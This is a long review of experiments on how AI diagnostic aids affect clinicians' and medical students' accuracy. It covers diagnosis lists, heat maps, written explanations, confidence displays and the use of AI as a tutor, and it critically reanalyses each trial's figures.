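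Doctors with the list were right in 57.4% of cases, and those without it in 56.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 10 percentage points worse with the list to 12 points better. The trial was large enough to detect a gain of about 15 points, so it could have missed a smaller one.

The researchers chose 16 cases, eight with the right diagnosis on the computer's list and eight without it. When the list included the right diagnosis, doctors who saw the list were right 84.1% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who didn't. When the list did not include it, they were right 30.7% of the time, compared with 38.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but they were in opposite directions and largely canceled out. Splitting the cases equally may therefore have hidden both a benefit and a harm.

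In Harada and colleagues' study, the cases that the computer got right were probably easier. Even doctors who never saw its list did much better on them (72.7%, against 38.6% on the rest). Harada and colleagues conclude that doctors' accuracy may depend on the computer's, because both groups together were right far more often when the diagnosis was on the list. The difference between doctors with and without the list is a better measure of its effect, and that was much smaller.

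When the list included the correct diagnosis, doctors who saw the list still left that diagnosis out of their answers 16% of the time. In 15% of all their cases (25% for interns and 9% for fully trained doctors), every diagnosis they wrote down was a wrong one from the list. The 15% figure may overstate the harm, since some doctors would have thought of the same wrong diagnoses without the list. The researchers did not report how often the comparison group wrote them down.

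### Checklists written by people

Educators were writing lists of diagnoses to reduce error before language models existed. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) tested one such list with 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with breathlessness, all played by the same actor, and could order any of 30 tests.

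One group of students gave only a final diagnosis. Another listed and ranked every diagnosis they considered. A third did the same but also received an alphabetical list of 17 causes of breathlessness, with a warning that the right one might not be there. The researchers made two versions of the list, each containing the right diagnosis for three of the six patients, so each patient's disease was on the list for some students and missing for others. This keeps differences in case difficulty from distorting the comparison, which was a problem in the Japanese trial.

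| What the students did | Right final diagnosis | Minutes per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave only a final diagnosis | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Wrote down and ranked possible diagnoses | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
| Same, with a list that included the right one | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Same, with a list that did not | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

Students given a list that included the right diagnosis put it among their own possibilities in 89% of cases, compared with 69% for those who had to think of every diagnosis themselves. Recognising a disease is easier than recalling it. Telling students to consider alternatives produced a gain of only 4 points, which could have been chance. Kämmer and colleagues note that earlier research had not shown that general reminders like this substantially reduce errors.

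A list may also give students more wrong diagnoses to choose from, even if it doesn't stop them from thinking of the right one. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, students still thought of it in 66% of cases, almost as often as students with no list. But they made it their final diagnosis in only 43% of cases, compared with 53% for students with no list. The groups were so small that this 10-point difference could be due to chance.

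Students were more confident with a list even when it did not contain the answer. After adjustment for case difficulty and whether the student was right, confidence was about 10 points higher with either version of the list than in the group that gave only a final diagnosis. As with GPT-4's ranked lists, the list may have looked complete, although the researchers had warned these students that it might not be. Students with incomplete lists also took the longest, averaging 81 seconds more per case than the group that worked without a list or a ranking.

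The long list did not make students order needless tests here, which is a common fear about giving such lists to doctors. But students in every group ordered at least 22 of the 30 tests on average, and the tests cost nothing and harmed nobody. In a hospital, following up a false lead could mean another scan or an invasive procedure.

Other trials of checklists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, found four studies. Two in cardiology reported better accuracy, and one in emergency care concluded that checklists could prevent errors by suggesting further diagnoses. Accuracy with a checklist of symptoms, however, was no different from usual care. In *Diagnostic Errors*, trainees in oral and facial surgery made slightly fewer errors with lists of diagnoses, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

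### When a checklist is worth using

Whether a list of diagnoses does more good than harm depends partly on how often it contains the right one. If the differences measured by Harada and colleagues are accurate, a list does as much good as harm when it includes the right diagnosis in about 41% of cases. For the Berlin students, the figure is about 31% when they are compared with students who made their own list. These figures are rough because the harm from lists that omitted the right diagnosis was uncertain in both trials, but they suggest that a list can be useful even if it is sometimes incomplete. A list is more likely to help in an emergency department, where 17 causes may cover most breathless patients, than in a clinic for rare diseases.

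A list can help a doctor only with cases she would otherwise get wrong, and only if she can recognise the right diagnosis on it. Kämmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which lists improved accuracy only on difficult cases. Interns may have the most to gain because they think of fewer diagnoses themselves, but in the Japanese trial they were also the most likely to write down only wrong suggestions.

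Ranking the diagnoses may also mislead doctors. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, the radiologists often accepted GPT-4's first diagnosis when the second was right. An alphabetical list doesn't favor the computer's first choice, but it leaves out useful information if the computer's ranking is good. No trial has compared a ranked list with an alphabetical list of the same diagnoses.

Checklists can also help doctors check a diagnosis they have already made. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* describes earlier experiments by Sibbald and colleagues in which clinicians used a checklist to review their diagnoses. The clinicians made fewer errors when reading heart tracings and when diagnosing common valve diseases by physical examination, and the relative benefit was similar at all levels of expertise. A checklist that prompts doctors to re-examine the evidence is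 less likely to introduce a false lead than one that suggests more diagnoses.

### Testing doctors without the list

The two experiments with lists of diagnoses, in Japan and Berlin, did not test participants later on new cases without the list. Nor did the experiments with anaesthetists and intensive-care doctors, who made some decisions without help, but only as a comparison for the assisted ones. Nagendran and colleagues varied the order of the cases to balance out any learning, not to measure it. The students in Berlin received no feedback on their answers, so anyone misled by the list had no way to find out.

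A delayed test would not be hard to arrange. In *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration*, Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning (2017) used a tutorial to teach final-year medical students a mnemonic intended to prevent reasoning errors. Two weeks later, they tested these students and a comparison group, 88 people in all, on ten cases. However, the groups were not equivalent and had taken no test beforehand, so a difference in their scores could have existed before the tutorial.

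A mnemonic is also easier to retain than a factor list, because it stays the same while the list changes with each patient. To learn from a series of lists, a doctor would have to notice which factors recur, how much each one matters and when its effect changes. Doctors in the intensive-care experiment would have had little chance to do that, because they saw 12 cases spread over four conditions and received no feedback.

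## Do explanations help doctors notice when the model is wrong?

One argument for showing doctors a model's reasons is that doctors will notice a wrong answer when the reasons for it are bad. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives an example from intensive care, where Deasy and colleagues built a model to predict which patients would die in hospital. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was one of the model's strong predictors of imminent death. If the pattern of religious visits changed, its survival estimates might be wrong. A doctor who saw "priest's visit" high on a list of factors would have good reason to distrust the estimate.

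A fluent reason may instead make a wrong answer easier to believe. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model's step-by-step reasons resemble human deliberation, which encourages readers to treat the model as an expert and defer to it. The steps may not match how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues also cite evidence that an explanation can raise trust even when its content is random. They want to discourage asking models to give users reasons at all, but they did not test their argument with an experiment.

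Doctors can use a model's reasons to catch a wrong diagnosis only if those reasons look worse when the diagnosis is wrong. They also have to notice the difference and overrule the model. Experiments can test whether this happens by giving doctors wrong recommendations, some with reasons and some without.

### Stated trust and actual reliance

Stated trust is how much a doctor says she trusts a model in a questionnaire or an interview. Reliance is how closely her decisions follow the model. A doctor can say she distrusts a model and still adopt its diagnosis, so a change in stated trust does not show whether she has become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

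In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies that had appeared by March 2023. Of the 778 articles they screened, ten qualified. Five reported that explanations increased clinicians' trust, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. Complex or contradictory explanations could lower trust. They judged the risk of bias to be at least moderate in all ten studies, one of which had only two physicians.

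Even the positive results are weak evidence about reliance. Evans and colleagues showed pathologists images with the regions behind a prediction marked, and 70% agreed that this increased their trust. That suggests they liked the explanations, but they might have trusted a wrong prediction just as much.

A study by Naiseh and colleagues, also in the review, addressed the question more directly. In it, 41 doctors and pharmacists considered a model's advice on chemotherapy. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. Earlier interviews by the same team suggest why. Some clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complicated or slow to read. Others misunderstood them, or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

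Doctors can also rate advice poorly and still follow it, so their ratings alone may not show whether they are guarding against mistakes. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when it had the AI label, but wrong advice made the physicians less accurate whichever label it had.

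Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They showed X-rays of arms and hands to 94 radiographers, the staff who take such images, more than half of them students. Each participant judged the images alone, then saw a heat map, and finally saw the model's verdict with its percentage confidence. The model had done well in the laboratory but got only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study right.

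The participants' stated trust fell during the study, which was appropriate for such a poor model. Even so, the feedback did not improve their accuracy when the model was wrong, although it generally did when the model was right. People can doubt a model in general without knowing which of its verdicts to reject. However, each person judged only three examinations, and nobody saw the verdict without a heat map, so the study cannot show what the heat maps contributed.

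Doctors' desire for explanations is also poor evidence that explanations help them notice errors. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 doctors and medical students, and 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses. Half of the diagnoses they then saw were wrong, and 50% of participants trusted the wrong ones. With the format they rated highest, a box around the finding and a written report, 32% of their diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but each person saw only one right and one wrong answer per format, so the ranking may reflect differences in the images more than in the explanations.

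Asking doctors to think about their trust may not be enough to correct it. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* describes an attempt to do this with physicians who read patients' histories and a computer's list of possible diagnoses. Their accuracy was no different from that of physicians who weren't asked to think about their trust, and they estimated the system's accuracy at about 30% above its true level. The researchers point out that physicians received no warning during the exercise when they trusted the system too much.

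### Heat maps that revealed a biased model

The experiment in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gave clinicians the best chance to notice a model's mistakes from its explanations, because it used models whose reasoning was visibly wrong. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who worked in hospitals across 13 American states took part.

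Each clinician read nine written cases about patients who were struggling to breathe, with their chest X-rays, and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term narrowing of the airways. Six cases came with a model's predictions. According to MDedge, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The explanations were heat maps laid over the X-rays.

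Some predictions came from models trained to be reasonably accurate, and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map coloured the collar bones, chest bones and spine, because thin bones are a sign of age. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a reader who understood the heat map could see that the model was using the wrong part of the image.

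Without a model, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, an article from the researchers' own institution, the University of Michigan, reports that accurate models raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which areas influenced the model. Biased models without heat maps lowered it by 11.3 points. Jabbour and colleagues report that heat maps recovered only 2.3 of those points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Clinicians who saw the biased models' heat maps still did about 9 points worse than with no model.

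Jabbour argues that, for an explanation to help, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. She must know that the colours on a heat map mark what influenced the model, not where the disease is. She must then notice that the colours lie on bone and conclude that the prediction deserves no weight. Finally, she has to forget the prediction and diagnose the patient herself, which the heat map does not help her do.

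The trial did not test a plainer explanation, such as a list of factors, which might have worked better. A list with "age over 80" at the top would have made the bias much easier to see. But pneumonia is common in old people, so a doctor might have found that factor reassuring. The priest's visit is easy to reject because nobody thinks that priests cause death, but many of the shortcuts that models learn are more medically plausible.

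The trial matters for regulation because it tested whether explanations help clinicians as regulators hoped. According to the University of Michigan account, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. The clinicians in this trial could review the models' explanations but mostly did not benefit from them. The heat maps did not make the biased models more persuasive either, unlike the written explanations in the next experiment.

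### Written reasons for right and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, measured the benefits and harms of explanations on the same scale. Their participants were 257 fourth- to sixth-year medical students at a teaching hospital in Wuhan, China, who chose medicines in exam questions, although the paper often calls them physicians and their decisions diagnoses.

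Each student worked through 15 cases. One case described a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack and abnormal blood fats, and asked which of five drugs he should take. The student first divided 100 percentage points among the drugs by how likely each was to be the right choice. She then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and divided the points again. The payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. "Accuracy" in this study means the share of points a student put on the right drug, so it can rise even if her top choice stays the same.

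GPT-4o correctly answered 73.4% of the 817 questions the cases came from. The students had averaged 61.7% on ten warm-up questions, so the advice could help most of them. The researchers randomly assigned students to see either the advice alone or the advice with a written explanation.

When the advice was right, students put 87.4% of their points on the right drug without an explanation and 93.7% with one, a gain of 6.3. When the advice was wrong, they put 14.3% on the right drug without an explanation and 9.4% with one, a loss of 4.9. Explanations therefore moved students towards the model in both cases. To find the overall effect, each change has to count in proportion to how often it occurs:

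$$0.734 \times 6.3 \;-\; 0.266 \times 4.9 \;\approx\; 4.6 - 1.3 \;=\; 3.3$$

Explanations raised accuracy by about 3.3 points overall, because the model was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong. With a less accurate model the gain would shrink. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, the good and the harm cancel out when

$$6.3\,p = 4.9\,(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{4.9}{6.3 + 4.9} \approx 0.44$$

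On these figures, explanations would help on average with any model that is right more than about 44% of the time. The gain would be 5.2 points with a model that is right 90% of the time and 1.8 points with one that is right 60% of the time.

The calculation assumes that both effects stay fixed as the model's accuracy changes, which is unlikely. Students who kept seeing obvious mistakes might stop believing the explanations. A very accurate model might make only subtle mistakes, which would be harder to catch. The calculation also treats all cases as equally important. If the cases the model got wrong were about three and a half times as serious as the others, the gain would disappear.

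The break-even point is low partly because the students already did so badly when the model was wrong that explanations could not lower their scores much further. Even without an explanation, they put only 14.3% of their points on the right drug when the model recommended a wrong one. People who were better at resisting unexplained advice could lose more points when a wrong answer came with a persuasive explanation. In an exploratory analysis, Khanna and colleagues looked at students who were more competent but appropriately unsure of themselves. With explanations, this group gained 3.6 points when the model was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. By the same formula, their break-even accuracy would be about 78%. GPT-4o scored lower than that, so they would have done slightly better without the explanations.

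### When the student was right and the model was wrong

An average over all the wrong recommendations includes many cases where the student would have been wrong anyway. Khanna and colleagues also split the cases by whether the student initially favoured the right drug. The table shows the share of points students put on the right drug after seeing the advice.

| Student's first choice | Model's advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
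|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations made little difference when student and model were both right or both wrong. When only one of them was right, explanations moved the student towards the model's answer by about 14 points, whichever of the two was right. The cases where the student was right and the model was wrong matter most for safety, because the student could have stopped the model's mistake. In those cases, most students gave up the right drug even without an explanation, and more did so when they were given one.

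The students also became more certain of their answers. Khanna and colleagues scored certainty from 0.2 (points spread equally over the five drugs) to 1 (all points on one drug). When the advice was wrong, the average score rose from 0.84 without an explanation to 0.89 with one. A doctor who is more certain of a wrong answer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

To measure how much weight the students gave the advice, the researchers calculated how accurate a student would have to think the model was to justify her change of mind. Suppose she thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being the right choice, and raises that to 85% after the model recommends it. By the paper's formula, she has treated the model as right about 77% of the time. (The paper's text gives 85% for this example, which does not follow from the formula.) On average, students who saw right advice with an explanation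 behaved as if the model were right 88% of the time, 15 points above its true accuracy. Students who saw right advice without an explanation behaved as if it were right 84% of the time, so most of the excess trust did not come from the explanations.

Khanna and colleagues think the harm arises because language models give equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers, while readers take a convincing reason as a sign that the answer is right. Their mathematical model assumes that the quality of explanations is the same in both cases. The results fit that assumption, but they would also fit a weaker one, in which reasons for wrong answers were slightly less convincing and the students didn't notice.

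### Showing the model's uncertainty

One possible remedy is to show the model's confidence. In an experiment by Khanna and colleagues, half of the students saw a single recommended drug, while the other half saw the model's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for the other.

| Advice shown | Model right, without explanation | Model right, with explanation | Model wrong, without explanation | Model wrong, with explanation |
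|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with percentages | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

When the model was wrong, doctors did 6.6 points worse with explanations if they saw the percentages and 3.1 points worse if they saw a single drug. Only the larger loss was statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues conclude that percentages make the harm from explanations worse, perhaps because a persuasive explanation makes doctors too certain despite the uncertainty the percentages show. But the difference between the two losses could easily be chance, since each has a standard error of more than 2 points.

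The table also suggests that percentages gave students some protection against the model's mistakes, and that explanations took most of it away. On the cases the model got wrong, students who saw percentages and an explanation did about as well as students who saw one drug and no explanation (11.6% and 10.4%). Part of the protection may have come from the second drug on the screen, which was sometimes the right one. But students who saw percentages were also less sure of the model when it was right, and without explanations the two formats gave almost the same overall accuracy (67.7% and 68.1%).

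### Explanations written to mislead

A second experiment on students found more harm relative to benefit than the first. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 111 medical students into three groups. The students had not yet begun clinical training, according to the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026). They answered 25 multiple-choice questions based on written cases from the American medical licensing exam. One group had no help from AI, another saw correct, expert-checked explanations, and the third saw flawed explanations that sounded authoritative.

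The misleading explanations significantly lowered the students' diagnostic accuracy, and the correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no help. Confidence rose with both kinds of explanation. Solan (2026) reports in *Study* that it averaged 1.42 on a three-point scale without AI, 1.90 with correct explanations and 1.92 with misleading ones. The students who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong, so low confidence was no longer a sign of a mistake.

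Teng and colleagues conclude that false explanations do more harm than correct ones do good, at least for students at this stage. Khanna and colleagues found the reverse, a gain of 6.3 points against a loss of 4.9, but the two trials used different comparison groups. In Khanna and colleagues' trial in Wuhan, the comparison group saw the model's advice without reasons. Teng and colleagues' comparison group saw nothing from a model, so the harm they measured combines the effect of a wrong answer with the effect of the reasons for it.

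It is harder to understand why the trial found no benefit from correct explanations, since they should help students answer multiple-choice questions. The trial had only about 37 students in each group, so it could have missed a modest gain. Ong and colleagues suggest that fluent, ready-made answers may keep learners from working through a case themselves, and they note that the students worked alone in an artificial test. The misleading explanations were also artificial, because the researchers intended them to be plausible and wrong. The trial estimates how much such explanations harm beginners but not how often a real model would produce them, and the overall effect depends on both.

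### When a poor explanation gives the model away

Most experiments only compare showing an explanation with showing none. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) also measured how good each explanation was, so they could see when a bad explanation helps people notice a wrong answer. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists.

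Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For every image, a model suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely, maybe or not present. The suggestion was right 70% of the time. A quarter of the images came with the suggestion alone, a quarter with a heat map, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter with both. The researchers led participants to believe they were using four different models, so that experience with one format would not affect how they treated the next. They also promised double pay to the top fifth of performers.

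Three radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, from 1 to 7. An explanation's accuracy is separate from whether the model's suggestion was right. A model can correctly detect pneumonia but describe it in the wrong part of the lung, or it can wrongly suggest pneumonia while accurately describing a shadow that has another cause.

Explanations could help clinicians notice that the model was wrong, but only when the explanations were poor. In one example, the model wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and clinicians who saw its poor explanations were more accurate than those who saw only the suggestion. When the model was wrong but its explanation was factually good, the explanation misled clinicians into agreeing. When the model was right, poor explanations led clinicians to doubt a correct finding. For example, they lowered clinicians' accuracy in a case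 where the model correctly detected that a patient had inhaled foreign material.

Explanations can warn doctors about wrong answers only to the extent that worse answers come with worse explanations. A doctor using a model that usually gives good explanations for its wrong answers would get few warnings. Kayser and colleagues chose their cases to include explanations of every quality in roughly equal numbers, so their results show how clinicians respond to good and bad explanations, but not how often a hospital's model would give a bad explanation with a wrong answer.

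Written explanations on their own led to significant over-reliance. Adding a heat map reduced it, and the combination was the most useful format overall, possibly because readers can check the two against each other. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heat map highlights the right lung, the reader knows that something is wrong. The texts in this study imitated sentences from real radiology reports, which name a sign and its location, so a trained reader had something to check.

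Not all explanations help doctors notice when the model is wrong. According to Zewe, the lay people in Xu and colleagues' experiment with photographs of moles found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation contains few claims that could be false, so it is easier to accept and less likely to expose an error.

### Does experience protect doctors?

Two other studies seem to conflict with these results. In Xu and colleagues' study, primary care physicians' accuracy hardly changed when the model was wrong. The radiologists tested by Spitzer and colleagues rejected most of GPT-4's wrong answers even after reading its step-by-step reasoning. Expertise is the obvious explanation for the difference, since both groups were qualified doctors, while the two experiments with the most persuasive wrong explanations tested students.

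Wrong advice can mislead even qualified doctors. The main evidence is Jabbour and colleagues' study, in which qualified clinicians who worked with hospital patients became 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw the biased models' predictions. Wrong advice also made the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' 2021 experiment less accurate, although they were reading the kind of image they specialise in.

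Part of the difference comes from the difficulty of the tasks. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians started at 73% accuracy and could lose much more than Xu and colleagues' physicians, whose accuracy was already low. Xu and colleagues' lay people are a fairer comparison, because they started at about 70%, though on a different task. When the model was wrong, they lost about 20% of their starting accuracy if they saw only its diagnosis and about 30% if they also saw a written explanation. Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians lost about 15% of theirs. This suggests that training gives some protection, but the comparison is rough, because the groups judged different images and a biased model can sometimes be right by luck.

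Expertise may matter most for written explanations. Written reasons made wrong advice more harmful for lay people judging moles and students choosing drugs, but had little or no such effect on the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study, who could compare the text with the scan. A student who does not know which drug suits a patient can rely only on the explanation. This would fit the idea that people can use an explanation to spot a mistake only if they could have found the mistake without it.

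In some tasks, the image itself also offers better clues to the model's mistakes than any explanation. Zewe reports that in Xu and colleagues' experiments, the AI did better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, while people did much better when an image contained atypical features or something unrelated to the disease. A person can see a pen mark or a bandage on the skin and suspect that it led the model to a wrong diagnosis, even without an explanation.

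### Hiding some of the explanations

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations selectively. In one version, the system gives its reasons only when the model's confidence is above the 85th percentile. In another, it gives them only to less competent doctors, because the experiment suggested that these doctors gain most. They estimate that always giving reasons would be worth $1.82 billion a year in health care, compared with $2.42 billion for the confidence rule and $2.59 billion for the competence rule.

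These sums rest on assumptions that go far beyond the experiment: that the world makes 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year, that each diagnostic error costs $11,000, and that practising doctors making diagnoses respond as students do when choosing drugs. Multiplying the first two figures by the 3.3-point gain gives about $182 billion, a hundred times the published value, so the estimate must include another adjustment or an error. The ranking of the three policies is more informative than the dollar amounts, but nobody has tested either selective rule on new participants. The rule based on confidence would work only if the model's confidence reliably indicated whether it was correct, and the rule based on competence would give persuasive reasons to the doctors least able to find errors in them.

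Khanna and colleagues present their results as a challenge to laws that require AI to be transparent, including the European Union's AI Act. The passage they quote requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and "use it appropriately". A developer could argue that a tested error rate, or a warning about the kinds of patients on whom a model fails, helps users do that better than a paragraph of reasons with every recommendation.

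Another proposal, which Xu and colleagues recommend, is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. The students in Wuhan recorded their own probabilities in every case before they saw any advice, but those who had started with the right drug still abandoned it when the model gave a persuasive reason for a wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so the students might have done even worse that way.

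## Do doctors or students know more after the model is switched off?

Medical students who had trained on lung scans with an AI model's annotations later scored about 71% on a test without the model. Students who had trained without the annotations scored about 68%. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this 3-point tutor effect in an experiment with 336 students. It also measured the tool effect, which is how much the model helped while students could see its output.

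### Lung scans with an AI's annotations

The researchers divided the students into four groups of 84. Two groups trained on scans with the model's annotations, and two trained on scans without them. Every student then judged 30 test scans for cancer. One group from each kind of training had the model's help during the test, and the other worked alone.

On annotated scans, the model outlined the suspicious spot and gave its density, volume and composition, along with a recommendation in the form of the probability that the spot was malignant. The other annotations describe features a student can look for on the next scan. They explain the probability only loosely, because they don't show how much each feature raised or lowered it.

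| Training | Test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 68% |
| With AI | Without AI | 71% |
| Without AI | With AI | 75–76% |
| With AI | With AI | 81% |

These percentages come from the paper's regression table because its text gives different figures in places. Having the AI during the test added 7 or 8 percentage points to the scores of students who had trained without it. This tool effect was more than twice the tutor effect, which was about one more correct scan out of 30.

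Students who had the AI both times scored 13 points higher than students who never had it. The two separate gains add up to only 10 or 11 points, so training with the AI may also have made its help more useful. These students may have become better at judging its output, or they may just have grown used to it and followed it more readily. Following it more readily would raise almost any student's score, because the AI alone got 85%, 4 points more than even these students. We can't tell from the average scores which explanation is right.

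### Fewer false alarms, more missed cancers

The 3-point gain came from fewer false alarms, which outweighed a rise in missed cancers. Training with the AI raised students' specificity from about 57% to 67%, but their sensitivity fell from about 79% to 75%. These figures and the overall scores are consistent with a test in which half of the 30 scans showed cancer. On that basis, a student who had trained with the AI raised an average of 1.5 fewer false alarms and missed 0.6 more cancers.

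Students could produce this pattern without learning anything about cancer, just by becoming more reluctant to call a spot malignant. Signal detection theory, a standard statistical model of such decisions, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If students in the comparison group had changed only in this way, until they cleared 67% of harmless spots, their sensitivity would have fallen to about 71%. The students who trained with the AI reached 75%, so they also seem to have become slightly better at telling cancer from harmless spots, although this estimate treats each group's average as if it came from a single reader.

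Some extra strictness was probably an improvement, because the comparison group called 43% of harmless spots malignant. Whether fewer false alarms justify more missed cancers depends on the patients. Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people with a spot on the lung, 100 of whom have cancer. At the rates in the study, students trained with the AI would raise 90 fewer false alarms than the comparison group but miss 4 more cancers. A false alarm might lead to another scan or a biopsy, while a missed cancer could be fatal. The rise in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the students had become safer readers.

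One strength of the design, which most experiments on explanations lack, is that it compares two groups who both trained and then worked without AI. But the students took the test right after training, so nobody knows how much they remembered a week later. They were also novices, who had more to learn than a radiologist would.

A lecturer also explained each annotation during the training, so the tutor effect was measured in a class taught with AI material. A student reading the same output alone might have learned less. No group trained with the probability alone, so the experiment cannot show whether students learned from the descriptions of the spot or from seeing which spots the AI rated as dangerous.

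A later working paper on this research, *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, describes two preregistered experiments with medical novices. It reports that AI input improves accuracy when given during either training or practice, and improves it more when given during both. The "error diversity" in the title matters for hospitals where two people read each scan. If both had learned from the same model and picked up its mistakes, the second reader would catch fewer of the first reader's errors.

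### Hip fractures, one week later

An older, smaller experiment did include a delay. In *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students' interpretation of hip fracture* (2020), Cheng, Chen and colleagues tested fifth-year medical students in Taiwan. Of the 34 who enrolled, 30 finished, 15 in each group. The researchers had built a model, HipGuide, from 3,605 pelvic X-rays. On a separate set of 100, it got 91% right, and its heat maps marked 95.9% of the fracture sites.

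All the students first judged 100 X-rays without help. A week later, the AI group judged another 100 with HipGuide's heat maps. One week after that, both groups judged a further 100 without help.

| Group | First test | With heat maps | Final test, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 75.7% | 88.9% | 84.9% |
| Comparison group | 75.9% | | 78.7% |

The AI group gained 13 points while the heat maps were on the screen, and was still 9 points above its starting score a week after the model was removed. The comparison group improved by about 3 points, so the tutor effect was about 6 points. Unlike the students with the lung scans, the AI group improved by about 9 points in both sensitivity and specificity, so they had not simply become more or less willing to report a fracture.

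The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the AI group judged 300 X-rays during the study and the comparison group judged only 200. If practice on another 100 had raised the comparison group's score by a further 3 points, extra practice would explain about half of the apparent tutor effect. A fair test would have given the comparison group the same middle session without the heat maps.

The result is also statistically fragile. The difference between the groups' gains was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and the difference between their final scores was not significant (p = 0.141). Comparing gains is reasonable because some students were better from the start. But with 15 students in each group, one or two unusual results could change the conclusion. The students were also volunteers, and they could learn to read X-rays elsewhere during the study.

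Weaker students gained the most from HipGuide. In the AI group, the correlation between students' first scores and their later gains was −0.83. Some of this could be luck, since people who do badly by chance tend to do better next time, but the comparison group showed almost no correlation (−0.02). A more likely reason is that HipGuide was right 91% of the time, so a student who already got 90% right had little to learn from it.

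HipGuide showed a heat map only when it diagnosed a fracture. The heat map therefore gave students the diagnosis as well as the location, and they may have learned from either. Cheng and colleagues believe that the heat maps helped students connect their knowledge of anatomy with what they saw on the film. That is plausible, but a label of "fracture" or "no fracture" might have taught them as much, and no group in the study saw only a label.

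### Doctors in training and in practice

Researchers have also used AI to train residents, who are qualified doctors learning a specialty. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Lyu and colleagues in which 12 radiology residents learned to assess breast ultrasound images. Residents who studied alone scored 38 out of 100 afterwards, those who trained with diagnostic software scored 52, and those taught in person by an expert scored 54. Training with the software appears to have worked nearly as well as being taught by the expert, but each group had only about four residents.

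In a larger trial by Chen and colleagues, also in the review, residents at several hospitals spent 18 months learning to diagnose thyroid lumps. Those who trained with AI and those who had specialist training both became more accurate than those who had conventional training. These two trials measured tutor effects only if the residents took their final tests without the software. Otherwise, the results combine what the residents had learned with the help they were still getting.

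The review's third example, RADHawk, is easier to classify. This system offers trainees knowledge relevant to their cases. It cut the time they took to write a report by 162 seconds and raised their graded accuracy by 14% in relative terms. These gains are a tool effect because they came while the trainees had the system.

There is hardly any evidence on this for fully trained doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews studies up to August 2026 and could include any that measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI. Only one of its nine main studies did, and it looked for a loss of skill in colonoscopy. The review's single author chose studies by judgement and did not aim for a complete list, so the review may have missed others. But none of the trials of explanations with radiologists, dermatologists and primary care physicians shows whether practising doctors diagnose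 new patients better after reading a model's reasons.

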